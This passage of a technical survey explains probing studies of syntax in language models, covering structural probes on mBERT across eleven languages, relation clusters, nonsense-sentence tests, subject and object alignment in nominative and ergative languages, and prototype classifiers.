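Here $n_s$ is the number of words in sentence *s*, and $d_B(i,j)$ is the squared distance between the vectors of words *i* and *j*. Dividing by the square of $n_s$ keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating the sum. For a new sentence, the experimenter computes all the distances and draws the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance.

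A small example shows why the distances are squared. If *dog* is at (0,0), *chased* at (1,0) and *cat* at (1,1), the verb is at distance 1 from both nouns, and the nouns are $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, from each other. Squaring gives 1, 1 and 2, which are the distances in the tree. This works because the two links are at right angles, so the squares of their lengths add up by Pythagoras' theorem. If every link in a tree has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, the squared distance between any two words equals the number of links between them. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) proves that any tree with *n* nodes fits exactly into *n* − 1 dimensions in this way.

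Ordinary distances would also work for these three words if they lay on a straight line. They stop working once a verb has three dependents, as in *yesterday dog chased cat*. Two words that are each one unit from the verb and two units from each other must lie on exactly opposite sides of it, and three words cannot all be opposite one another. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* reports that squared distances also worked considerably better in practice.

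### Eleven languages

Chi and colleagues trained structural probes on UD trees in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Farsi, Finnish, French, German, Indonesian, Latvian and Spanish. They acknowledge that this sample does not represent the world's languages, because each language had to have a large treebank and appear in mBERT's training text. One baseline, the chain, links each word to the next. The other is a copy of mBERT that keeps the trained vectors for word pieces and positions but has random attention layers, much like the untrained ELMo in the earlier part-of-speech experiments.

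They scored the probes in two ways. Edge accuracy is the percentage of links in the UD tree that also appear in the reconstructed tree, ignoring direction and relation. The distance correlation is a rank correlation that compares the order of all predicted distances with the order of the true ones, and it equals 1 if the orders are identical. These are the averages over the eleven test languages:

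| Source of the tree | Edge accuracy | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of neighbouring words | 47.9 | 0.554 |
| Randomised mBERT | 52.9 | 0.649 |
| Probe trained on the best single other language | 68.5 | 0.777 |
| Probe trained on all ten other languages | 70.4 | 0.786 |
| Probe trained on all eleven languages | 74.1 | 0.804 |
| Probe trained on the test language | 76.8 | 0.824 |

The Stanford AI Lab post measures transfer as a share of the gap between the better baseline and a probe trained on the test language. In edge accuracy, a probe trained on the best single other language closed 62.3 percent of that gap, and one trained on all ten other languages closed 70.5 percent. Much of what the probe uses is therefore common to several languages, but training on the test language still helps.

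The figure for the best single language overstates how well transfer works, because Chi and colleagues picked that language for each test language after seeing the results. Their scores for all 110 pairs of different languages average 60.7. In 22 of the pairs the transferred probe did worse than the better baseline, and in 13 of those 22 the training language was Arabic or Chinese. Transfer between two languages can also work better in one direction than the other. A probe trained on English reached 66.6 percent on Finnish, well above the baselines, while one trained on Finnish reached 55.3 percent on English, where the randomised model scored 57.4. However, the same Finnish probe clearly beat the randomised model on the distance correlation (0.732 against 0.659), so it had learned something about English structure that did not show up as correct links.

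The probes worked best on layers 7 and 8 of mBERT's twelve. Accuracy stopped improving once the subspace had about 64 to 128 directions, so the structure the probe can find takes up a small part of the 768-number vector. Chi and colleagues also measured the average angle between the subspaces of different languages. Spanish and French were closest, at about 54 degrees, though even their subspaces were far from identical. Czech and Chinese were furthest apart, at about 62 degrees. Transfer tended to be better between languages whose subspaces were at a smaller angle.

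Chi and colleagues also tested whether the shared structure depends on word order. Some languages nearly always put adjectives before the noun and others nearly always put them after it, while French does both. They scored probes trained on languages from each group only on the links between French nouns and adjectives. Probes from adjective-first languages found 84.3 percent of the links when the French adjective came before the noun and 86.2 percent when it came after. Probes from noun-first languages found 86.6 and 88.1 percent. So a probe trained on one order did about as well on the other. The test is fairly easy, however, because adjectives usually stand next to their nouns and the score ignores direction. A probe that tends to link neighbouring words would also do well with both orders.

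### Relations as directions

The probe's training data contain the number of steps between words but no names for the links. To find out whether the subspace nevertheless separates subjects from objects, Chi and colleagues took every pair of head and dependent and subtracted one vector from the other:

$$\mathbf{v} = B(\mathbf{h}_{\text{head}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{dep}})$$

In the three-word example, *chased* minus *dog* is (1,0) and *chased* minus *cat* is (0,−1). Both have length 1, as the probe is trained to give every link, but they point in different directions. The distances do not determine these directions, because rotating the three points would leave every distance unchanged. The subject link could therefore point in different directions in different sentences without increasing the probe's training loss. If subject links do point in similar directions across many sentences, the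 regularity comes from mBERT's vectors.

Chi and colleagues plotted these differences in a 32-dimensional subspace using t-SNE, a method that arranges points on a page so that close neighbours stay close, and coloured each point by its UD relation. In a subspace trained only on English, English and French links with the same UD relation fell into the same cluster. Spanish links also formed clusters in a subspace trained on the ten other languages. The randomised model produced much less coherent plots, with many clusters for single words, such as one for English *for* and another for French *pour*.

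A plot of 100,000 links from all eleven languages mostly agreed with UD. Subjects were separate from objects, and the *it* of *it is cold*, which UD also treats as a special case, was separate from ordinary subjects. The main differences were as follows:

| Words | Treatment in UD | Clusters in mBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives that modify a noun | One relation | One cluster for adjectives before the noun, another for those after it |
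| Determiners | One relation | Separate clusters for definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives; definite articles at the start of a sentence stand apart |
| Negation, such as *not* | Grouped with other adverbial modifiers | A cluster of its own |
| Indirect objects | Separate from direct objects | Together with direct objects |
| Obliques, such as *from the room* | One relation | Near the start of a sentence, mostly with subjects; elsewhere, with objects |
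| *who* in *the man who is hungry* and *that* in *I know that she saw me* | Two different relations | One shared cluster |

Some of these differences are reasonable grammatical distinctions that UD doesn't draw, such as negation, which had its own relation in an earlier version. Others seem to follow position. The Stanford AI Lab post suggests that mBERT sorts nouns into those before the verb and those after it, which would explain why obliques cluster with subjects or objects depending on their position. In a language like English, that sorting would separate most subjects from most objects even if mBERT had no category of subject. The adjective clusters also depend on word order. Order made no difference to the French test, though, because a link can have the right length whichever way it points.

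### How strong the evidence from the plots is

Chi and colleagues judged the agreement with UD by eye and left for future work a count of how many links fell into the cluster of their UD relation. Judging from t-SNE plots is also risky, because the sizes of the clusters and the gaps between them can mislead. As a precaution, they repeated the English and French plot with four values of the setting that controls how many neighbours t-SNE considers, and the clusters appeared each time.

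Principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, showed no significant trend when used to reduce the 32 directions to two. This is weaker counter-evidence than it may seem, since two directions may be too few to separate eleven relations. A more informative comparison used PCA instead of the structural probe to reduce the 768 numbers to 32, and then applied t-SNE. The major groups were still visible, so they do not depend on the probe. But the subject and object clusters now overlapped, adjectives after the noun split up by language, and several small clusters each contained a single language and had no common grammatical function. The subspace trained on trees thus seems to remove some of what is specific to one language or to a word's meaning.

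The links came from UD. The Stanford AI Lab post notes in a footnote that the method assumes mBERT would pair the same heads and dependents as UD does. Some clusters are more informative than others. Links between nouns and articles could form a group merely because articles have similar vectors, regardless of what mBERT encodes about the relation. Subjects and objects are a better test because both usually link a noun to a verb.

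For some language pairs, Chi and colleagues also could not rule out that transfer came from shared vocabulary. Word pieces that occur in both languages start with identical vectors, which could help a probe trained on one language work on the other. They point out that pairs with very little overlap also showed some transfer, and later experiments used models trained without any shared vocabulary. Finally, Chi and colleagues state that their methods cannot show whether these properties affect mBERT's predictions.

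### Other ways to draw the tree

Every probe so far used UD trees, in which *chased* links directly to *room* in *chased the cat from the room*. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) compared UD with a rival scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), in which *chased* links to *from* and *from* links to *room*. SUD also makes the auxiliary *has* the head of *has chased*. If a model's vectors fit one scheme much better, that might show which kind of structure the model had learned.

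To recover the direction of links, they added another of Hewitt and Manning's probes. It finds a transformation under which the squared length of a word's vector matches the word's depth, or number of steps from the root. The shallower word of a linked pair is then the head. They fitted both probes to mBERT and to separate ELMo models for 13 languages.

UD fitted better on average, by 3 points at mBERT's layer 7 and by 4 points in a weighted average of all layers. The difference exceeded 10 points in Italian and Japanese. Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish were exceptions, mostly in the first four and last two layers. Cutting every treebank down to the size of the smallest hardly changed the difference.

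Most of the gap seems to come from the shape of the trees. SUD puts function words between content words, which makes its trees taller (5.9 steps on average, against 4.2 for UD). Across languages, the extra height of SUD trees had a correlation of 0.82 with UD's advantage. Basque, Turkish and Finnish use endings where Italian uses prepositions, so their trees have similar heights under the two schemes. Kulmizev and colleagues also trained full parsers on the same data, and these scored almost equally on the two schemes (89.9 percent of heads correct for UD and 89.6 for SUD). The information needed for SUD trees was therefore available, but the structural probe was worse at extracting it. UD's advantage may reflect how well squared distances suit flatter trees, so it doesn't show that mBERT organises sentences in UD's way.

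Recent work on decoder models suggests that their vectors contain distinctions absent from UD distances. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and tested them on English questions such as *What did she see him eat?*, *What did she expect him to eat?* and *What did she think he ate?* In all three, UD puts *him* or *he* one step from *eat* or *ate*. But the probe's distance was longer with *expect* than with *see*, and shorter with *think*, in most layers of every model. The extra word *to* could explain the longer distance with *expect* but not the shorter one with *think*.

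Chen and Chin explain the pattern with phase theory, part of Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program, in which speakers build sentences in stages. The theory makes no predictions about distances between vectors, so they added the assumption that a model represents words from the same completed stage closer together. Agreement between *he* and *ate* could be a simpler explanation. To test it, they kept the words of a sentence the same and replaced the model's vector for the main verb, for example putting a vector for *think* in place of one for *expect*. They measured probe distances for two pairs of words and for swaps in both directions. In 8 of the 13 models, all of these distances moved as predicted. A structural probe trained on UD trees also responds to differences that UD does not mark, and this result does not depend much on whether phase theory is right.

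### Nonsense sentences

A probe could also reconstruct trees from meaning. Dogs chase cats, so a probe that has learned which kinds of words tend to belong together can link *dog* and *cat* to *chased* with little knowledge of grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) removed this cue in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*. They replaced many of the words in English test sentences with invented ones that looked like English and had suitable endings, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", and kept the trees the same. They trained probes on ordinary sentences, using vectors from the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and compared results on ordinary and nonsense sentences.

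All the scores fell on both versions of the structural probe. On the variant trained directly to predict correct links, the three models lost an average of 15.4 points of edge accuracy, although BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline with no information about context. For the original probe, a simple baseline was the tree made of the most common links for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline in distance correlation shrank by 53 percent, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank by 77 percent. GPT-2 fell just below a baseline that links each word to the next (0.580 against 0.584).

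Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning, but decline to draw conclusions about the models. A probe trained on ordinary sentences has learned to use cues that are missing from nonsense. One trained on nonsense might do better, but they did not have enough invented words to train one. Invented words are also unlike anything in a model's training text, so the model's vectors for them may be less reliable. The experiment covers only English, but the concern also applies to transfer between languages, since mBERT may give *dog* and its Finnish translation *koira* similar vectors.

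They also argue that undirected, unlabeled trees are too simple a target. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible such trees, and some are far more common than others. Adding directions and UD's relation labels raises the number to more than one billion.

### Adding directions and labels

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, built a linear probe for this harder task. It combines a structural probe on mBERT's layer 6 with a linear classifier on layer 7, which predicts each word's relation to its head from the word's own vector alone. The probe starts with the word that most resembles a root, then repeatedly attaches the nearest remaining word to the tree. All links point away from the root.

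For English, the classifier chose the right relation for 86 percent of words. This measures what the t-SNE plots could only suggest, although this time the probe was trained on labels. Averaged over 13 languages, the whole probe found the right head for 67 percent of words, and both the right head and the right relation for 60 percent. A full parser, whose training also adjusts mBERT itself, reached 91 and 88 percent. The parser has 183 million adjustable numbers, compared with the probe's 127,000.

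The probe did nearly as well as the parser on articles, prepositions and auxiliaries, probably because each of these relations involves a few words with similar vectors. Relations that many different words can have were harder to identify. English links a subject to a noun or adjective almost only with *be*, and the probe identified this relation with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent in Japanese, where more words can serve as the link. The probe also did poorly on clauses that serve as subjects or objects. But it recognised nouns as subjects fairly well, and as objects and obliques less well. A noun's word class is not enough to distinguish these roles, so the vectors must contain some information about context.

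When Müller-Eberstein and colleagues applied the parser to languages it had not been trained on, its score for heads and relations together dropped from 88 to 35 percent. The probe scored another 13 points lower, at about 22 percent. These are averages over all pairs of languages, including very distant ones such as Arabic and Japanese. They are not directly comparable with Chi and colleagues' scores, but they show how much harder transfer becomes when the probe must also predict directions and labels. The probe's scores were still a good guide to the parser's. Of two treebanks that could be used to train a parser for a new language, the one with the higher probe score would be the better choice an estimated 94 percent of the time.

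### What the probes get wrong in larger models

A probe can score well on average and still make systematic errors, because most links in a text are short and easy. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, examined these errors using English vectors from Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They tested the structural probe and the Polar Probe, which builds on Chi and colleagues' observation about directions. The Polar Probe is trained to find a subspace in which links with the same relation point the same way and links with different relations are at right angles.

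Both probes did worse the further apart two linked words were. In sentences such as *The mouse quickly and silently moves*, a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell for links deep in the tree, and at a depth of ten steps the probes were no better than the model's raw vectors. The predictability of the words made little difference. This is consistent with the results on nonsense sentences, because surprising words still have meanings that a probe can use, unlike invented words.

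The Polar Probe made its most striking errors when a noun other than the subject stood next to the verb. In sentences of the form *The mouse by the cat moves*, it often linked *moves* to both *mouse* and *cat*, and it produced more wrong trees than right ones. It made more mistakes when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, so that the verb could agree with either. Closeness to the verb also mattered in sentences with nested clauses, such as *The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves*. The probe was most accurate on the innermost subject and verb, *fox* and *protects*, which are deepest in the tree but adjacent in the sentence.

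Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned this bias from their training data, where most linked words are neighbours. Alternatively, the models may encode structure in a form that no linear probe can capture, or may themselves represent some sentences wrongly. The misleading noun affected BERT-large, which processes the words on both sides of each word, somewhat less. Despite these errors, the probes were far more accurate overall than a baseline that links nearby words, so they do not rely on closeness alone.

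If the errors came mainly from the models, then models with poor probe scores should also make more grammatical mistakes. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used a benchmark of English sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, and counted how often each model gave that sentence the higher probability. The structural probe's edge accuracy explained only about 5 percent of the variation in these scores, which was not statistically significant. The models' scores were fairly close together, so a weak relationship would be hard to detect. But Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the probe had found the relevant link in individual sentences from some of the harder tests, such as the link between subject and verb in tests of agreement. The probe's success on that link coincided with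 the model's success on the sentence pair in only 40 to 60 percent of cases.

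## Subjects and objects in languages that mark them differently

Subject links and object links form separate clusters in mBERT, but this may not show that the model has a general category of subject. The labels came from UD, which gives *the dog* the same relation in *the dog slept* and in *the dog chased the cat*. Many languages treat these two nouns differently, so "subject" is a hard case for any claim that languages share their grammatical categories.

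### Three roles and two ways to group them

Linguists who compare languages distinguish three roles. A is the subject of a verb that has an object (*the dog* in *the dog chased the cat*), O is the object (*the cat*), and S is the subject of a verb without an object (*the dog* in *the dog slept*). Listeners need some way to tell A from O, or they would often not know who chased whom. S can't be confused with another subject or object in its clause, so it needs no marking of its own, and languages with case endings usually give it the same case as A or O.

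In *Alignment of Case Marking of Full Noun Phrases*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures, Comrie illustrates the two systems with Latvian and Hunzib, a language of the eastern Caucasus.

| Language | Sentence | Word by word | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvian | *putn-s lidoja* | bird-NOMINATIVE flew | The bird (S) was flying. |
| Latvian | *bērn-s zīmē sun-i* | child-NOMINATIVE draws dog-ACCUSATIVE | The child (A) is drawing a dog (O). |
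| Hunzib | *kid y-ut'-ur* | girl slept | The girl (S) slept. |
| Hunzib | *oždi-l kid hehe-r* | boy-ERGATIVE girl hit | The boy (A) hit the girl (O). |

In Latvian, S and A are both in the nominative, and O has a different ending. Linguists call this nominative alignment. Hunzib has ergative alignment. S and O have the same form, with no ending, and only A has the ergative ending *-l*. English nouns have no such endings, but most English pronouns follow the nominative pattern (*she slept*, *she chased him*).

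Comrie compared how 190 languages mark full nouns. In 98 of them, case does not distinguish S, A and O at all. Another 52 are nominative and 32 are ergative. Four have a different form for each role. In the last four, S nouns tend to take the case of A when they refer to someone acting deliberately, and other S nouns take the case of O.

### A classifier that never sees intransitive subjects

In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Chi and colleagues (2021) used these differences to test mBERT. They trained classifiers to separate A from O in one language, then applied them to S nouns, which the training data had not included. The classifiers could only label these nouns A or O. If mBERT's vectors for S resemble those for A, the classifiers should label most S nouns A, as in a nominative system. If the vectors resemble those for O, the result should look ergative. An ordinary probe for UD's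 subject relation could not have tested this, because its training data would already have put S and A under one label.

For each of 24 languages, Papadimitriou and colleagues took 1,012 A nouns and 1,012 O nouns from a UD treebank, choosing that number so that Basque, one of the few ergative languages available, would qualify. They left out pronouns and set the subjects of passive verbs aside for later. For each language, they trained a separate classifier on mBERT's input layer and on each of its twelve other layers, 312 classifiers in all.

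Each classifier had a hidden layer of 64 units and about 49,000 weights, easily enough to memorise its 2,024 training words. But the conclusions depend less on accuracy than on how the classifiers labelled words from categories or languages that were not in their training data.

In the training language, accuracy on A and O peaked at about layers 7 to 10, where it exceeded 90 percent for most languages. The classifiers labelled S mostly as A, but less consistently than they labelled A nouns as A. The gap between S and A was widest for Basque, Hindi and Urdu, the three languages in the sample with ergative marking. Classifiers trained on these three had a greater tendency to label S as O, but the result was not fully ergative. Papadimitriou and colleagues suggest that mBERT leans towards the nominative pattern because nominative languages dominate its training text. Classifiers trained on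 Finnish and Estonian also leaned towards O, although both languages are nominative, so alignment is not the only influence.

Case endings could explain the Basque result even if the model has no abstract knowledge of alignment. In *Martin etorri da* ("Martin has arrived"), *Martin* has no ending. In *Martinek Diego ikusi du* ("Martin has seen Diego"), *Martinek* (A) has the ergative ending *-ek* and *Diego* (O) has no ending. A classifier that relied only on traces of this ending would label *Martin* in the first sentence as O.

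UD annotation may have biased the result in the other direction. Papadimitriou and colleagues counted a noun as S if it was the subject of a verb with no object in the tree. Basque speakers can leave out an object that is clear from context, as in *Martinek ikusi du* ("Martin has seen it"). UD has no entry for the missing word, so the rule counts *Martinek* as S despite its ergative ending. Such errors would make S look more like A in Basque than it is. Papadimitriou and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot handle dropped subjects and objects, which are common in many languages.

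The three ergative languages are also poor examples of ergativity. Comrie classes Basque as a split-S language because some of its intransitive verbs take an ergative subject. Hindi uses the ergative only in the perfective aspect, for completed events, and follows the nominative pattern in the imperfective. Even in the perfective, an O noun can have its own marker, so S may match neither A nor O. A fully ergative result was therefore unlikely. A more precise test would separate Hindi sentences by aspect and Basque verbs by the case they give to S.

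### Transfer to other languages

Papadimitriou and colleagues then applied each classifier, unchanged, to the other 23 languages. At layer 10, transfer accuracy on A and O averaged 82.61 percent over all pairs of languages, where random guessing would score 50, and it exceeded 90 percent for several pairs. Classifiers were not unusually more accurate in their own training language than in other languages. English did not stand out as a training language or a test language. A classifier cannot transfer this well by recognising the endings of one language, so mBERT must encode the difference between A and O in a similar way across many languages.

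The classifiers also partly carried over the training language's treatment of S to other languages. Those trained on Basque, Hindi or Urdu labelled more S nouns as O than the others did. In a regression, the case system of the training language shifted the probability of the label A by 0.11 (p < 0.05). This is better evidence about alignment than the Basque result alone, since English nouns have no ergative ending to detect. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that mBERT's vectors for A and O reflect the alignment of the language, even though it can't be determined from any single sentence with an A and an O.

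But this comparison is between three languages and 21, and two of the three, Hindi and Urdu, are very closely related. The Basque classifier was also hard to train, and a less accurate classifier might label more S nouns as O for reasons unrelated to alignment. Alternatively, classifiers trained on ergative languages may give more weight to whether a noun refers to something that acts deliberately, so they would tend to label S nouns such as *the lake* in *the lake froze* as O.

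### Passives, animacy and case

To find out what the classifiers relied on, Papadimitriou and colleagues looked at three properties that linguists associate with typical subjects: agency, animacy and case. In *the lawyer was chased by a cat*, the lawyer is the grammatical subject but not the agent. The classifiers did not clearly assign such nouns to either A or O, even at layer 10, where they separated the two well. Nouns for people and animals were on average 16 percent more likely than other nouns to receive the label A, whatever their role. Nouns in the nominative or ergative were 15 percent more likely to receive the label A than nouns with the same role in other cases.

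Papadimitriou and colleagues argue that mBERT encodes being a subject as a matter of degree, a view some linguists already held. Comrie, whom they cite, describes the typical subject as both the agent and the topic of its sentence. *He* in *he kicked the ball* is both, while *the lake* in *the lake, which Jack Frost visited, froze* is not an agent and is less clearly the topic.

A boundary learned in one language separates A from O in many others and groups most S nouns with A, even though S and A often differ in meaning. This is evidence for a single category. But the classifiers seem to have found a mixture of "subject" and "agent" rather than a purely grammatical category, which would include the subjects of passives and ignore animacy.

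That mixture may come from the classifiers' training data rather than from mBERT. Without passives, nearly every A noun in the data was both the grammatical subject and the more agent-like of the two nouns, so training did not require the classifiers to distinguish these properties. mBERT could encode each property sharply, in different directions, and a classifier that used both would still give passive subjects a probability near one half, so its graded output does not establish that the category is graded inside the model. Training on active and passive sentences together would be a better test, because the classifier would then have to rely on whatever the two kinds of subject share.

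Animacy is a confound when probing for a purely grammatical category, but many languages make it part of their grammar. Spanish puts *a* before an object that is a specific person, as in *María vio a Juan* ("María saw Juan"), but not before the object in *María vio el libro* ("María saw the book"). Deng, Xu and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Differences in Typological Alignment in Language Models' Treatment of Differential Argument Marking*, added similar artificial markers to English text and trained small GPT-2 decoder models on it. The models learned rules that marked unusual nouns, such as animate objects or inanimate subjects, better than rules that marked the usual ones, with average accuracies of about 85 percent and 68 percent respectively. Decoder models evidently also learn which nouns are typical subjects and objects.

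### Word order and typical meanings

A classifier may not need grammar if word meanings usually reveal who did what. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) measured how often meaning alone is enough. They took a verb, its subject and its object from real sentences, removed case endings and agreement, shuffled the words and asked people which noun was the agent. Given *chewed*, *bone* and *dog*, for example, people can easily tell that the dog did the chewing. People chose correctly about 89 percent of the time in English and 87 percent in Russian. A neural network trained on a similar task in 30 languages reached a median of 87 percent, although its input kept any case endings the words had.

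These scores are higher than the average transfer accuracy in *Deep Subjecthood*. The tasks differ, since choosing between two nouns when the verb is shown is easier than labelling one noun. But a transfer score in the eighties is clearly possible with little or no grammar if mBERT represents word meanings similarly across languages.

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, therefore tested sentences in which a noun's meaning suggests the wrong grammatical role. They used the English version of BERT and the decoder model GPT-2, and trained classifiers of the same design on 864 A nouns and 864 O nouns. They also trained a classifier on the models' fixed word vectors, which don't vary with context. They called a noun a prototypical subject if this classifier labelled it a subject, and a prototypical object otherwise.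 *Chef* would normally be a prototypical subject and *onion* a prototypical object.

Classifier accuracy was high in every layer for nouns in their prototypical role. For nouns in the opposite role, the classifiers were mostly wrong in early layers and became accurate only after the middle of the network. The early errors are expected, because these nouns are defined as the ones that the context-free classifier gets wrong. The later recovery is more informative, because only context can produce it. Because prototypical nouns are much more common, an average over all nouns would have hidden this difference and made grammatical role look available from the first layer.

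Context includes the other words in the sentence and their order. To isolate the effect of order, Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped subjects and objects in real sentences, turning *the chef chopped the onion* into *the onion chopped the chef*. In the higher layers, the classifiers labelled the nouns correctly in both versions. Since both versions contain the same words, the vectors must reflect word order.

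To test whether a noun's approximate position in the sentence is enough to identify its grammatical role, Papadimitriou and colleagues scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, then trained and tested new classifiers on them. Accuracy fell almost to chance for nouns in unexpected roles but hardly changed for prototypical nouns, so approximate position is not enough to override a noun's usual role.

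The results were similar for GPT-2, which has processed only the words up to and including the noun. Those words are often enough in a simple English clause, because an object follows its verb and a subject does not. The swaps therefore cannot rule out that the models only sort nouns by whether they come before or after the verb, as mBERT's relation clusters also suggested. The experiment covers only English and does not include S, so it cannot show whether mBERT uses endings in the same way in languages with freer word order.

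### Ergativity in decoder models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the test on S with decoder models. The closest studies examine either agents or the case forms that models prefer. For example, *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) trains linear probes to find agents, patients and other roles defined by meaning.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared sentence vectors from BERT and three decoder models, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. In all four, the vector for *the lawyer saved the author* was closer to the vector for *the author saved the lawyer* than to the one for *the author was saved by the lawyer*. People who rated such sentences judged the two with the same meaning to be more similar. Linear classifiers also extracted little information about agents from the sentence vectors,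 although some of BERT's attention weights did contain it.

This seems to conflict with the results for passives in mBERT, where agency made a difference. But Denning and colleagues mostly used a single vector for the whole sentence, whereas *Deep Subjecthood* used the vector of each noun. Denning and colleagues also chose pairs of nouns that could plausibly swap roles. Passive subjects in ordinary text are often inanimate, so animacy may account for some of the classifiers' uncertainty about them.

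Small decoder models can learn ergative marking if their training text contains it. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *From Parallels to Divergence*, converted English text into 96 artificial languages and trained GPT-2 models from scratch on each. In the nominative languages the ending *-ca* marks O (*dog chases catca*), and in the ergative ones it marks A (*dogca chases cat*). They then measured how often a model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. These are the average scores over 34 kinds of test, not all of them about case:

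| Word order | Nominative languages | Ergative languages |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, verb, object | 94.1 | 89.3 |
| Subject, object, verb | 87.0 | 84.6 |
| Verb, object, subject | 86.2 | 89.0 |

Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld suggest that a system is easier to learn when sentences with and without an object begin the same way. With the verb in the middle, nominative marking makes both kinds of sentence begin with an unmarked noun followed by the verb. With the verb first, ergative marking makes both begin with the verb followed by an unmarked noun. Basque and Hindi usually put the verb last, and in that order the nominative advantage was only 2.4 points. Such a small advantage favours the suggestion that mBERT's nominative lean comes from its mix of training languages, though results from small models of artificial languages are indirect evidence about mBERT.

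Models trained on real text often fail to produce ergative forms. In Georgian, "father" is *mama* in "father builds a house" but takes the ergative form *mamam* in "father built a house". *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (Gallagher and Heyer, 2026) tested models on sentences with a choice of three case forms for one noun. When the ergative was correct, five encoder models chose it 24.4 percent of the time on average, below the 33 percent expected from guessing, and mBERT chose it 8 percent of the time. Most of the errors were nominatives, which are 24 times as common as ergatives in the Georgian treebank.

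Gallagher and Heyer scored the two decoder models on the probability of the whole sentence. One model chose the ergative correctly 16 percent of the time. The other, mGPT-ka, did so 84 percent of the time; it was the largest model tested and had received extra training on Georgian. Its score shows that a decoder model can learn the ergative form, but every S noun in the test was in the nominative, so the experiment does not show how the model groups S with A and O.

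In Hindi, the ergative marker *ne* requires a perfective verb. *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Kryvosheieva and Levy, 2024) found that every multilingual model tested handled this rule well except mBERT, which failed to prefer the perfective in sentences with the marker. Yet Hindi is one of the three languages in which *Deep Subjecthood* found signs of ergativity in mBERT's vectors. Either those signs reflect something other than alignment, or mBERT encodes information about alignment that it does not use when it predicts the verb.

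## Prototype classifiers for word classes and relations in mBERT and LLaMA

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained a classifier on one language and applied it unchanged to others, which works only if the boundary between two categories runs in the same direction in both languages. Xu and colleagues dropped this requirement. In their first experiment, they fitted a separate probe in each language and used it to give every category a position. They then compared these positions between pairs of languages to see whether, for example, adjectives lie closer to nouns than to verbs in both. They tested word classes and grammatical relations in 43 languages with mBERT and in 20 with the decoder model LLaMA-7B.

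### One point per category

A prototype classifier represents each category by one point, the average of its examples, and assigns a new example to the category with the nearest point. Xu and colleagues adapted the version that Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) developed in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* to sort images into categories with only a few examples each. Snell and colleagues trained a neural network to map images to points so that each category's average would represent it well. Such a network can rearrange its input a great deal, and Xu and colleagues wanted to study the arrangement already present in a language model's vectors, so they allowed only a linear map.

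The map is a matrix *A* that turns the model's vector **x** into a vector of *m* numbers, *A***x**. If $D_k$ is the set of training examples of category *k*, the prototype of that category is the average of the mapped examples:

$$\mathbf{c}_k = \frac{1}{|D_k|} \sum_{\mathbf{x} \in D_k} A\mathbf{x}$$

The probability of a category depends on the squared distance to its prototype, compared with the distances to all the others:

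$$p(y = k \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert A\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{c}_k \rVert^2)}{\sum_{j} \exp(-\lVert A\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{c}_j \rVert^2)}$$

Training adjusts *A* to maximize the probability of the correct categories, and the prototypes change as *A* does. For word classes, **x** is the vector of the word. For relations, it is the head's vector minus the dependent's, as in the cluster plots by Chi and colleagues.

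For example, suppose *m* is 2 and the prototypes are at (0, 0) for nouns, (3, 0) for verbs and (0, 2) for adjectives. A word at (1, 0.5) has squared distances of 1.25, 4.25 and 3.25 from them. The exponentials of the negative squared distances are about 0.287, 0.014 and 0.039. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.84 for noun, 0.04 for verb and 0.11 for adjective.

Despite the squared distances, this is a linear classifier. Write **z** for *A***x** and expand the square:

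$$-\lVert \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{c}_k \rVert^2 = -\mathbf{z} \cdot \mathbf{z} + 2\mathbf{c}_k \cdot \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{c}_k \cdot \mathbf{c}_k$$

The first term is the same for every category, so it cancels when the formula turns scores into probabilities. As Snell and colleagues point out, the rest is the score of a linear probe with weights $2\mathbf{c}_k$ and constant $-\mathbf{c}_k \cdot \mathbf{c}_k$. In the example, the scores are 0 for noun, −3 for verb and −2 for adjective, which give the same three probabilities as before.

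An ordinary linear probe can set each category's weights and constant independently. In a prototype classifier, both depend only on the category's prototype, which is computed from *A* and the training examples. The border between two categories therefore lies halfway between their prototypes. In the example, the border between nouns and verbs is at 1.5 on the first axis, no matter how much more common nouns are. This restriction gives every category a position, so researchers can measure its distance from the others.

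### Accuracy within each language

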